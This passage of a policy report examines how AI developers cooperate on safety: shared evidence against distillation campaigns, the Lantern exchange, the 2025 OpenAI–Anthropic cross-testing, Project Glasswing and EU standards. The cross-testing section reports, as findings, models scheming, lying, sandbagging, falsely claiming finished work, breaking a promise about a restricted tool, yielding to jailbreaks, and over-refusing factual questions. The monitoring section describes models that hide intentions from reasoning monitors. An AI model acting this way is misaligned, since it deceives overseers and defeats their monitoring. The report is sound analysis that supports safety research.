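The companies' own publications better show what they could usefully compare. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* traced several campaigns to particular laboratories using internet addresses, data about requests and the campaigns' infrastructure. One campaign, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, involved more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. The accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. In some cases,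 unnamed industry partners confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms. Some developers were therefore comparing evidence at least six weeks before Bloomberg's report, though Anthropic didn't say whether they did so through the Forum.

Comparing evidence helps developers because the operators spread their requests across several providers. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They found that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI deliberately divided their work among providers so that none would see all of it. Suppose each developer investigates any group of accounts that sends more than 10,000 similar requests a day. An operator that sends 6,000 a day to each of three developers stays below every threshold, but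 the developers would notice the total of 18,000 if they compared their records.

Stopping distillation serves security because a copied model lacks the original's safeguards. Meserole told Congress that no effort to secure critical infrastructure would work without a parallel effort against distillation. Stopping distillation also protects the original developer's sales. The three agencies say distillation greatly shortens a developer's work and lowers its costs, which would help that developer undercut the company whose model it copied. Blocking a suspicious account serves both purposes, so it is unclear whether this kind of commercial protection should count as safety work.

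Each company gains directly from catching people who copy its models, so the case is weak evidence that rivals will also share warnings when most of the benefit goes to the public. There is also no good evidence yet that the sharing reduced distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes operators who manipulated the company's models into reproducing their protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, three months after Bloomberg's report. The security agencies also describe operators whose systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Sharing may have made these campaigns slower or more expensive, but the companies have published nothing that shows by how much.

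The agencies also list Grok among the targets. Its maker, xAI, was still not a member of the Forum in June, so the members' exchange lacked xAI's evidence unless members got it some other way.

### Information sharing and analysis centres

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) for ordinary cyberattacks date from the late 1990s, and each serves one sector. A bank that finds malicious software can send its centre a digital fingerprint of the file and the internet address it came from. The centre passes these to other members, usually without naming the bank, so they can block both.

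Security companies share threat indicators even though they compete directly. Brown (2026) writes in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* that his employer, Trinity Cyber, sends several thousand indicators a week to the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security firms. In return, it receives other members' indicators and research they haven't yet made public.

Warnings about AI models are harder to use. When an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer with little supervision) reaches a system it should not have reached, there may be no faulty software to repair and no fingerprint to block, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Jailbreaks pose a similar problem because an attacker can reword one in many ways. Firm B in the example therefore had to test and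 train a filter, where a bank could have added an address to a list.

In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told three government offices to set up a separate centre for sharing information about AI threats, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 an official called the plan an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). OpenAI has begun to work with an existing centre that serves state and local governments. In September the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and that centre to explore how AI can improve those governments' defences. The pilot could help the small public bodies that Meserole worries about, which are not part of the Forum's exchange.

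### Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child abuse online, launched an exchange called Lantern in 2023. When a company finds that a user has broken its rules against child sexual exploitation, it acts against the user, reports any crime to the authorities and uploads a "signal" to Lantern. The signal may be a username, a web address, a keyword or a hash, which is a digital fingerprint of an image or video. Other companies check whether it matches anything on their own services. Lantern doesn't close accounts automatically, so each company must review matches under its own policies.

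Payment companies joined a pilot in August 2024, since many abusers buy and sell images or extort money from children. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, Block, Western Union and later PayPal could read signals but not send any. They used a separate database, and technology companies sent them only cases with a confirmed financial element. The pilot became permanent in 2025.

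One case in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* shows how payment companies can help. After a request from the police, Meta found a man who was sharing abuse images and apparently paying for access to children. Block used Meta's signals to find 18 linked accounts on its Cash App payment service, then closed them and reported them to the authorities. The payments alone would have been hard to link to child abuse.

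Lantern also publishes annual totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled | 26 | 31 |
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| New signals | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals with account details | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Companies that reported results | 10 | 26 |
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses removed or blocked | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Images, videos and other content removed | 7,048 | 17,778 |

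Companies shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024, but acted against 69% fewer accounts, even though more of them reported their results. One likely reason is that shared account details, which can lead a company straight to an abuser, fell by 87%, while hashes and web addresses increased. The Tech Coalition also wants signals about more recent events, because companies had often already found and dealt with the older ones themselves. It warns that changes in how companies track results affect comparisons between years, and one large company could account for much of the drop.

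The results count only actions beyond those of the company that sent the signal, and they are minimum figures because reporting is voluntary. They show that recipients used some of the warnings, which the Forum has not shown for its own. A count of closed accounts doesn't measure how many children were safer as a result, how many abusers opened new accounts or how many users lost accounts by mistake. The signals don't measure how common abuse is either, since they include only what companies choose to share.

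AI-related abuse is a small but growing part of what companies report through Lantern. They shared 5,641 signals about it in 2025, up from 327 the year before. Most were links to services that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. All of the signals came from social media companies, and the Tech Coalition hopes to bring in more companies that sell AI products.

### Where these exchanges break down

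Members of an exchange can receive warnings without sending any. Suppose that preparing a warning places a burden of 1 on a firm, in staff time and embarrassment, and saves each of the other five members of the Forum 0.5. If every member sends one warning, each gains 2.5 and bears a burden of 1. A member that sends nothing still gains 2.5. The others could stop warning it, but its model would then stay open to attacks that they know how to prevent, and the public would bear much of the harm. It may be better to publish which members contribute. The Tech Coalition names the companies that contribute regularly to Lantern, and their number rose from 12 to 23 in 2025. A member that sends nothing isn't always free riding, however, since the pilot's rules didn't allow payment companies to send signals.

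A member can also meet its obligations with warnings that are late or trivial. Meserole wants exchanges to favour useful information over volume, and a small Lantern trial supports this. A company sent usernames directly to the one other platform that the offenders were using, and that platform acted against 73.5% of them. A deadline might reduce lateness, but the Forum cautions that tight deadlines can make incident reports unreliable, and the same is probably true of warnings.

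Leaks are a greater danger for the Forum's exchange than for most others because a collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals. Every new member adds people who could lose or misuse it. Lantern requires two-factor authentication and restricts access to dedicated staff. Governments may also want the data. In 2024, three participating companies told the Tech Coalition they had received requests for information related to Lantern.

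Companies also fear that a warning could be used against them as proof that they knew about a flaw. A former US government council on critical infrastructure gave its members some protection from antitrust and regulatory action. Its replacement does not, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Health-ISAC's security chief says the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies silent. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security.

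Even if the Forum's six members shared everything perfectly, their exchange would leave out many of the models that criminals can use. The Forum plans to try sharing with other companies, starting with frontier developers. Smaller developers may lack the staff to take part. BSR found that abusers may move to smaller platforms with weaker defences, and that companies need dedicated people to check Lantern's signals before acting on them. The same is likely to be true of AI, where a company that receives a warning has to reproduce the attack before it can stop it.

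Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, pose a further difficulty because the developer can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people already have. A warning is therefore most useful before release. In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange that would cover both open and proprietary systems. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented the plan as a draft for public comment. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and no single company could control the findings. Members would also face deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

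Chinese developers will probably be the hardest to include. They release capable models that criminals anywhere can use, so warning them about a dangerous flaw could do as much good as warning an American developer. But the Forum's members reportedly use their exchange to detect when some of these companies copy American models, and they are unlikely to share their detection methods with them.

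## Opening models to rivals and to other industries

A company that warns its rivals about a jailbreak chooses what to reveal. It has less control if it lets them use the model, because they may find faults it didn't know about. AI developers have sometimes accepted that risk so that a rival could test a model. They have also given companies in other industries access to a model with dangerous abilities, so that those companies could repair their own systems before the model's general release.

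### The joint evaluation of 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In its report of 27 August, OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between AI developers.

All six models were already on the market. OpenAI used Claude through Anthropic's public API (application programming interface), which lets customers' programs send requests to a model. OpenAI could therefore see what the models wrote but not how they worked inside. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. The models kept their trained tendency to refuse certain requests, which was part of what the companies wanted to test.

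Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic used simulated scenarios to test for sabotage, attempts at self-preservation, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and cooperation with misuse. Many of the scenarios were long conversations about difficult or high-stakes situations. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic thinks companies should compare notes on such tests because one team can't explore all the possible scenarios.

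OpenAI's tests included the following. The average scheming rates come from Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users try to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | o3, o4-mini and both Claude models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in more often |
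| Factual questions | The model answers without searching the web | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 scenarios, 100 runs of each | Average rates were below 25%; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

OpenAI used "scheming" to mean lying, deliberately underperforming or pursuing a goal in ways that defeat its purpose. In one scenario, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that the tool would produce a much better result. In another, it gets an impossible programming task and may falsely claim to have finished. Letting a model reason at length before answering didn't reliably reduce scheming, and Opus 4 schemed more often with reasoning on than off.

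Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than the Claude models, especially at refusing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned.

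The ranking on factual questions depends on how one scores a refusal. Opus 4 refused 62% of the questions about music, answered 19% correctly and got 19% wrong. Sonnet 4 refused 81%, answered about 5% correctly and got about 14% wrong. Sonnet 4 made fewer errors, but Opus 4 gave a correct answer about four times as often. OpenAI prefers a refusal to a wrong answer, though it also thought the Claude models' caution made them less useful.

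### What the companies could conclude from it

Both companies acknowledged that the comparison wasn't entirely fair. OpenAI knew its own models better than it knew Claude, and it had developed many of its tests by attacking its own models. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude the conversations people had used to get particular OpenAI models to ignore their instructions. A model with different weaknesses would do well on such a test without being safer overall. Anthropic used Claude models to score the answers and conceded that its set-up may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

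OpenAI also found errors in its own scoring. Its automatic grader rated the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, but staff who read the answers attributed most of the gap to grading errors. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people while appearing to obey the law. Opus 4 instead gave advice on treating all applicants equally, and the grader counted this as a failure. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude. A company that tests only its own models may not notice that its grader mainly recognises the way those models refuse.

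OpenAI's report contains less evidence that the exercise made any model safer. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings about OpenAI's models generally matched its existing research priorities, and that it had already seen its reasoning models' strengths in its own tests. It did value some test scenarios outside its usual range, including ones about whistleblowing and spirituality. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said was much better at resisting misuse, but it didn't attribute any particular improvement to Anthropic's tests.

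All of these rates come from artificial situations designed to make models fail, so a scheming rate of 20% doesn't mean that a model deceives one customer in five. OpenAI warned against drawing broad conclusions from the results.

### A dispute over access

On 1 August, after the tests but before the companies published their results, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to develop competing products (The Decoder, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*). OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and said the decision was disappointing.

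The American Bazaar, citing Wired, reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models at coding, writing and safety. Such a comparison can help a developer make its model safer, but it can also help the developer win customers from the rival. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception is hard to apply because benchmarking measures how well a model performs, which a competitor also wants to know.

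Both companies published their results despite the dispute, but a tester that depends on a rival's goodwill can lose its access at any time. An agreement that sets out what the tester may do, and for how long, would reduce that risk.

### Talks about a second round

Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic both wanted to extend the testing to more subjects and future models, according to AI News' *OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing*. The companies have not published a second round, but they came close to agreeing on one in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September.

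A Chinese summary of that article, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to models the other already sold, but not unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. These terms would have made access more secure than in 2025, but neither company could have found faults in the other's new models before their release.

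*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons after it reached the contract stage. Ehsan suggests two obstacles, liability and distillation. If a rival warns a company in writing about a fault and the company releases the model anyway, anyone the model harms can use the warning in court. A company that refuses to let rivals test its models avoids creating such evidence.

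That gives a company's lawyers good reason to dislike the idea, but it also gives the public a reason to want it. Damages do the most good when only the careless firm pays them, and a rival's written warning would help prove which firm was careless. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing probably has to become mandatory, because a rule for everyone would remove the advantage of staying out.

Distillation looks like the lesser obstacle, at least for tests like those of 2025. OpenAI's jailbreak test took about 1,200 prompts for each model, and its scheming tests took 1,300 runs, although each run had several steps. By comparison, the campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek involved more than 150,000 exchanges. A contract could limit the number of requests and still allow thorough testing. Elon Musk, who wants rivals to test one another's models before release, argues that companies could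 also check the tester's logs for signs of copying, according to 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*.

Musk was already calling for rivals to review new models before release in July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. As a first step, he suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. In September he described how companies could open new models to their competitors, which would run their own tests and warn of any problems they found. He argues mainly that developers stop seeing their own mistakes and may train a model to pass familiar tests without making it safer. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan.

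Testing before release would catch faults earlier than the 2025 exercise could, but it would also show rivals how capable the next model is. A rival that learned it was only slightly behind might hurry, as in the theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues. Musk's other suggestion, that companies publish their testing tools, avoids this problem because developers can run one another's tests on their own unreleased models. Anthropic has published one such tool, Petri, which uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. However, a developer that runs the tests itself can keep bad results private.

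In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind to address safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The work might eventually include more cross-testing.

### Rivals compared with independent testers

A rival has some advantages as a tester. It employs people who build similar models, it has test suites that outsiders haven't seen, and it may gain customers if it finds a serious fault. But it may exaggerate what it finds, or go easy on a company that is about to test its own models. Ehsan worries that two dominant developers could certify each other, which would make it harder for smaller companies to compete but wouldn't make models much safer.

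Independent testers have sometimes had better access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and gave the company their findings before the model's release in December 2024, according to NIST, the agency that housed the US institute. They had access for only a limited period, but OpenAI could have acted on their findings before any customer used the model.

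Independent reviewers can examine a company's reasoning as well as its model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against people's interests on their own. It concluded that the risk of their contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report in October 2025, together with a review by the independent evaluator METR. METR also reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing the dangers of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and recommended changes. A company might find it harder to show a competitor this kind of internal work.

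Independent testers have weaknesses too. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so it has a reason not to offend the developer, whereas a rival doesn't depend on the developer for its income.

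The 2025 exercise doesn't show whether rivals or independent evaluators test more thoroughly, partly because OpenAI had designed its scheming scenarios with Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. A fair comparison would give a rival and an independent group the same model, access and time, and count the serious faults that each found. Without such a comparison, the best evidence favours independent testers with access before release, because they can find faults while the developer can still fix them easily.

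A rival may still be worth adding as a second tester, because the overlap between the two companies' findings helps the developer estimate how many faults it has missed. Suppose the developer finds 40 faults in its model and the rival finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The rival has found 60% of the developer's 40. If the two searched independently, the rival's 30 would also be about 60% of all the faults, which puts the total at about 50. Together they have found 46, so about 4 remain. If only 12 were the same, the estimated total would be 100, and about 42 would remain. The estimate will be too low if both companies look in the same places, which is likely when they use similar tests.

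### Pooled research

Companies can also study a problem together without opening their models. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper about the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. People or software can read this text for signs that a model may be about to misbehave. OpenAI's summary of the paper described such monitoring as "fragile but effective".

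The ability to monitor models' reasoning is fragile because developers could lose it without meaning to. If they punish a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them, and future models may do more of their reasoning in a form that nobody can read. The paper makes a nonbinding recommendation that developers measure how well monitoring works and consider the results when they train and release models. If unreadable reasoning turns out to be faster or cheaper, developers will face a collective action problem, because a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable would fall behind.

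The joint evaluation also illustrated why it helps to study several companies' models. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even while deceiving. A monitor that worked well on o3 might therefore miss more deception by Opus 4.

Companies also pool money. In October 2023 the founders of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million, mainly to pay outside researchers to develop new ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. A non-profit, the Meridian Institute, was to administer the fund with advice from a committee of independent experts, company experts and people experienced in grant-making. This made the fund only partly independent of the companies, since company experts had a say and researchers who wanted another grant had a reason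 to keep the companies happy.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at attacking software to sell to everyone. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic named 11 partners at the launch:

- **Cloud and software:** Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft
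- **Chips, devices and network equipment:** Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia
- **Security:** CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- **Banking:** JPMorganChase
- **Open-source software:** the Linux Foundation

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic seems to have chosen mostly organisations whose software many others rely on. This protects people efficiently, because when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. None of the 11 named partners was a hospital, a water or power company, or an insurer.

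Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they introduced large customers to an expensive product. The donations matter more to volunteers who maintain widely used software, since they may have no staff to handle a sudden increase in reports.

Anthropic reported at the launch that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Finding a flaw helps defenders only once someone has checked the report, written a patch and persuaded users to install it. The number of vulnerabilities patched would therefore be a better measure of the program's success than the number found.

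Partners agreed to share information and good practice with one another as far as they could. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixed vulnerabilities it could safely disclose. Organisations outside the program therefore had to wait for lessons that members could share immediately. Some delay is hard to avoid because details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

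Google and Microsoft build AI models that compete with Claude, but Anthropic let both use a model that it didn't sell to the public. Its draft agreement with OpenAI covered only released models. Opening the model to Google and Microsoft was easier because they are also large suppliers of computing to Anthropic and maintain software used by billions of people. Companies seem readier to open a model to a rival whose products complement their own.

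### How large the jump was

If Mythos Preview was little better than the models already on sale, Anthropic's restrictions protected few people and mostly brought the company publicity. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence was less clear on whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

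Attackers need to exploit a flaw, while defenders mainly need to find and repair it. A model that can exploit flaws also helps defenders tell which ones are dangerous and should be repaired first. Still, Epoch's findings are stronger evidence for keeping the model from attackers than for the claim that partners gained a great advantage in defence.

A seven-month lead is also temporary. If other developers had kept to the trend, they would have caught up by about November 2026. Anthropic itself shortened the period by launching Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, so outsiders got much, but not all, of Fable 5's ability.

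### What firms outside the group lose

Members of Project Glasswing had about nine weeks between its launch and the release of Fable 5. How much that helped depended on how fast they could repair their software. Suppose a company finds 450 serious flaws in the first week and can repair 20 a week. After nine weeks it has repaired 180, and 270 remain. A similar company outside the program would still have all 450, unless it had found some with an older model and repaired them. The member would gain more from an engineer who can write repairs quickly than from another few weeks of early access.

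An outside firm's losses also depend on where its software comes from. A small hospital that runs mostly standard products benefits when its suppliers fix them, provided it installs the updates. If it installs them late, it may be worse off than before, because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw. A bank that has written much of its own software gets little help from other companies' fixes. It has to look for flaws in that software with weaker models, while JPMorganChase uses a stronger one.

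For security companies, the loss is more directly commercial. An excluded firm that competes with CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks can't offer its customers the same protection, and may lose customers even if its own products are just as good. These firms have the most obvious grievance. There is also a claim that the program may breach antitrust law. Excluded firms would probably have suffered less if Anthropic had published criteria for joining and admitted any security company that met them, though each new member makes it more likely that someone will leak or misuse the model.

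Members also risk losing a model they have come to depend on. In the summer of 2026, the White House identified a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government then imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A company that had built its defences around either model had to manage without it, while attackers could still use other developers' models.

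## Writing technical standards across industries

A technical standard is a written specification that any company can follow and an auditor can check, such as a format for recording where a photograph came from or a procedure for managing risk. It depends less on goodwill between two firms than an arrangement like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, which could test each other's models only as long as both wanted to. But a standard takes years to agree on, and the companies that will have to follow it write much of the text.

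### From proposal to certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for the same purpose in 2021. The members of both committees are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. A company takes part by joining one of these and asking to send an expert. The work then goes through six steps:

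1. A national body or the committee itself proposes a subject. In SC 42, two-thirds of the countries voting must approve, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. A working group drafts the text. Its experts represent themselves and their employers, not their countries, and they work by consensus, which means that nobody keeps up a serious objection.
3. National bodies send in comments, and the working group has to deal with each one.
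4. The countries vote. In Europe this normally happens twice, at a public enquiry and again in a formal vote on the final text.
5. The national bodies publish the standard and, in most cases, sell it.
6. A company that wants a certificate hires an independent auditor, because ISO and CEN don't certify anyone.

ISO gives each country one vote. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, not counting abstentions, so a result of 20 to 8 isn't enough. At CEN and CENELEC, a draft needs the support of at least 55% of the countries voting, and those countries must have at least 65% of the total population of the countries voting. If only the 27 EU countries voted, Germany, France and Italy could defeat a draft that the other 24 supported.

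Patents need separate rules, because a company could otherwise persuade a committee to adopt its invention and then charge everyone for using it. ISO and IEC ask patent holders to promise to license their patents, either free or on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If a holder refuses, the committee has to leave the invention out.

Companies join a consortium directly and usually pay more for a seat on the board. Their engineers write the specification and the board approves it. This process can be much faster because no country has to vote, but outsiders have no right to a hearing. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be an especially narrow consortium, with three developers as founders.

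The Coalition for Secure AI, which started in July 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS, publishes guidance and software tools rather than specifications. Its sponsors hold the board seats, but anyone can contribute. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an AI agent protocol that connects models to other software, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year, before Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. By then programmers had already chosen the protocol, so a committee had little left to debate. The drawback is that one firm's early decisions spread before others could object. For example, the first version had no standard way to check who was connecting to a remote server, and Anthropic added one about four months later.

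### Who has the time and the votes

Who writes the standards matters most in Europe, because the EU's AI Act leaves much of its detail to JTC 21, a European standards committee. The Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the European Commission's request, is presumed to meet the matching requirement. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption begins only after the Commission reviews the finished standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

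*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who said online that they worked on JTC 21. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. However, in a February 2026 reply to the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the European Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

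The two figures may conflict less than they seem to. Corporate Europe Observatory could count only people who advertised their role, while the survey covered only those who answered it. Some of the independents in the survey may also be consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped with business. JTC 21 doesn't publish its experts' employers, and even Commission staff with access to its files can see only which national body appointed each expert.

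The number of people on a committee is a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the drafts and at most five wrote them. Experts typically pay for their own travel, and one non-profit took nine months to get access to the documents. The EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. According to the European Commission, the consumer group ANEC gets about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000, but this has to cover their work on all kinds of standards. These groups can speak in JTC 21 but can't vote.

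A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert described people from seven countries making much the same point, and added, "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." A company with an employee on each of ten national committees doesn't get ten votes, because each committee must agree on its own position and the head of its delegation has to follow it. But the company can argue its case in ten places, while a small German firm can do so in only one. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three of the delegations.

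The Commission answers that standards need industry's technical knowledge and that companies are their main users. Those are good reasons to have many engineers help write the standards, but not to keep their employers secret.

### A dispute over what counts as risk

Competitors on a standards committee mostly fight over whose existing practice becomes the rule, because a company whose internal policy resembles the final text has little to change, while its rivals may have to rebuild their procedures. Companies that operate worldwide also want European standards to match international ones, so that they only have to do the work of complying once.

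The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 concerned ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations should manage their AI systems. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large US technology companies pushed for Europe to use it as the quality management standard that the AI Act requires. A Microsoft employee had edited the text in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item.

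Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a bank's lending model wrongly rejects 5,000 people a year. Fixing it would cost €2 million, while the bank expects to lose €500,000 in missed business and legal claims if it does nothing. A manager who considers only the risk to the bank would leave the model alone. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if it costs the bank nothing.

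The European Commission eventually ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose. JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and writing the rest from scratch. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay because they preferred to keep the work at ISO. The evidence for that is thin. Companies that sell in many countries have a legitimate reason to want a single standard, and that alone would have led to the same dispute.

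### The late European standards

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. By then the two bodies had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

The plans that JTC 21 presented in late 2025 show how quickly its dates slip. They appear in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025):

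| Standard | Plan in December 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Public enquiry to close on 22 January 2026 | Formal approval closed in June 2026; in force since 14 October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Finish the draft by mid-December 2025 | German public enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Public enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Went to enquiry on 28 May 2026; publication listed for 30 May 2027 |

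The later dates come from CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Digital Policy Alert, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*. If the last of these dates holds, companies will get the standard on human oversight about two years after the original deadline.

Commission officials mainly blamed the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. adamleonsmith's blog post *What happened* also cites the complexity of the task, the size and diversity of the committee, and requirements in the Act that no international standard covered. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. It later sent back the cybersecurity draft, which the group had to rewrite thoroughly. The working group on risk management had more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

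In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up the development of standards. If a draft passes its public enquiry, they may publish it without the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. A flaw that a hospital spots in a draft could therefore be published uncorrected. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the organisations also asked JTC 21 to let small groups of already active experts finish the texts. That probably saves time, but it favours those who could already afford to take part.

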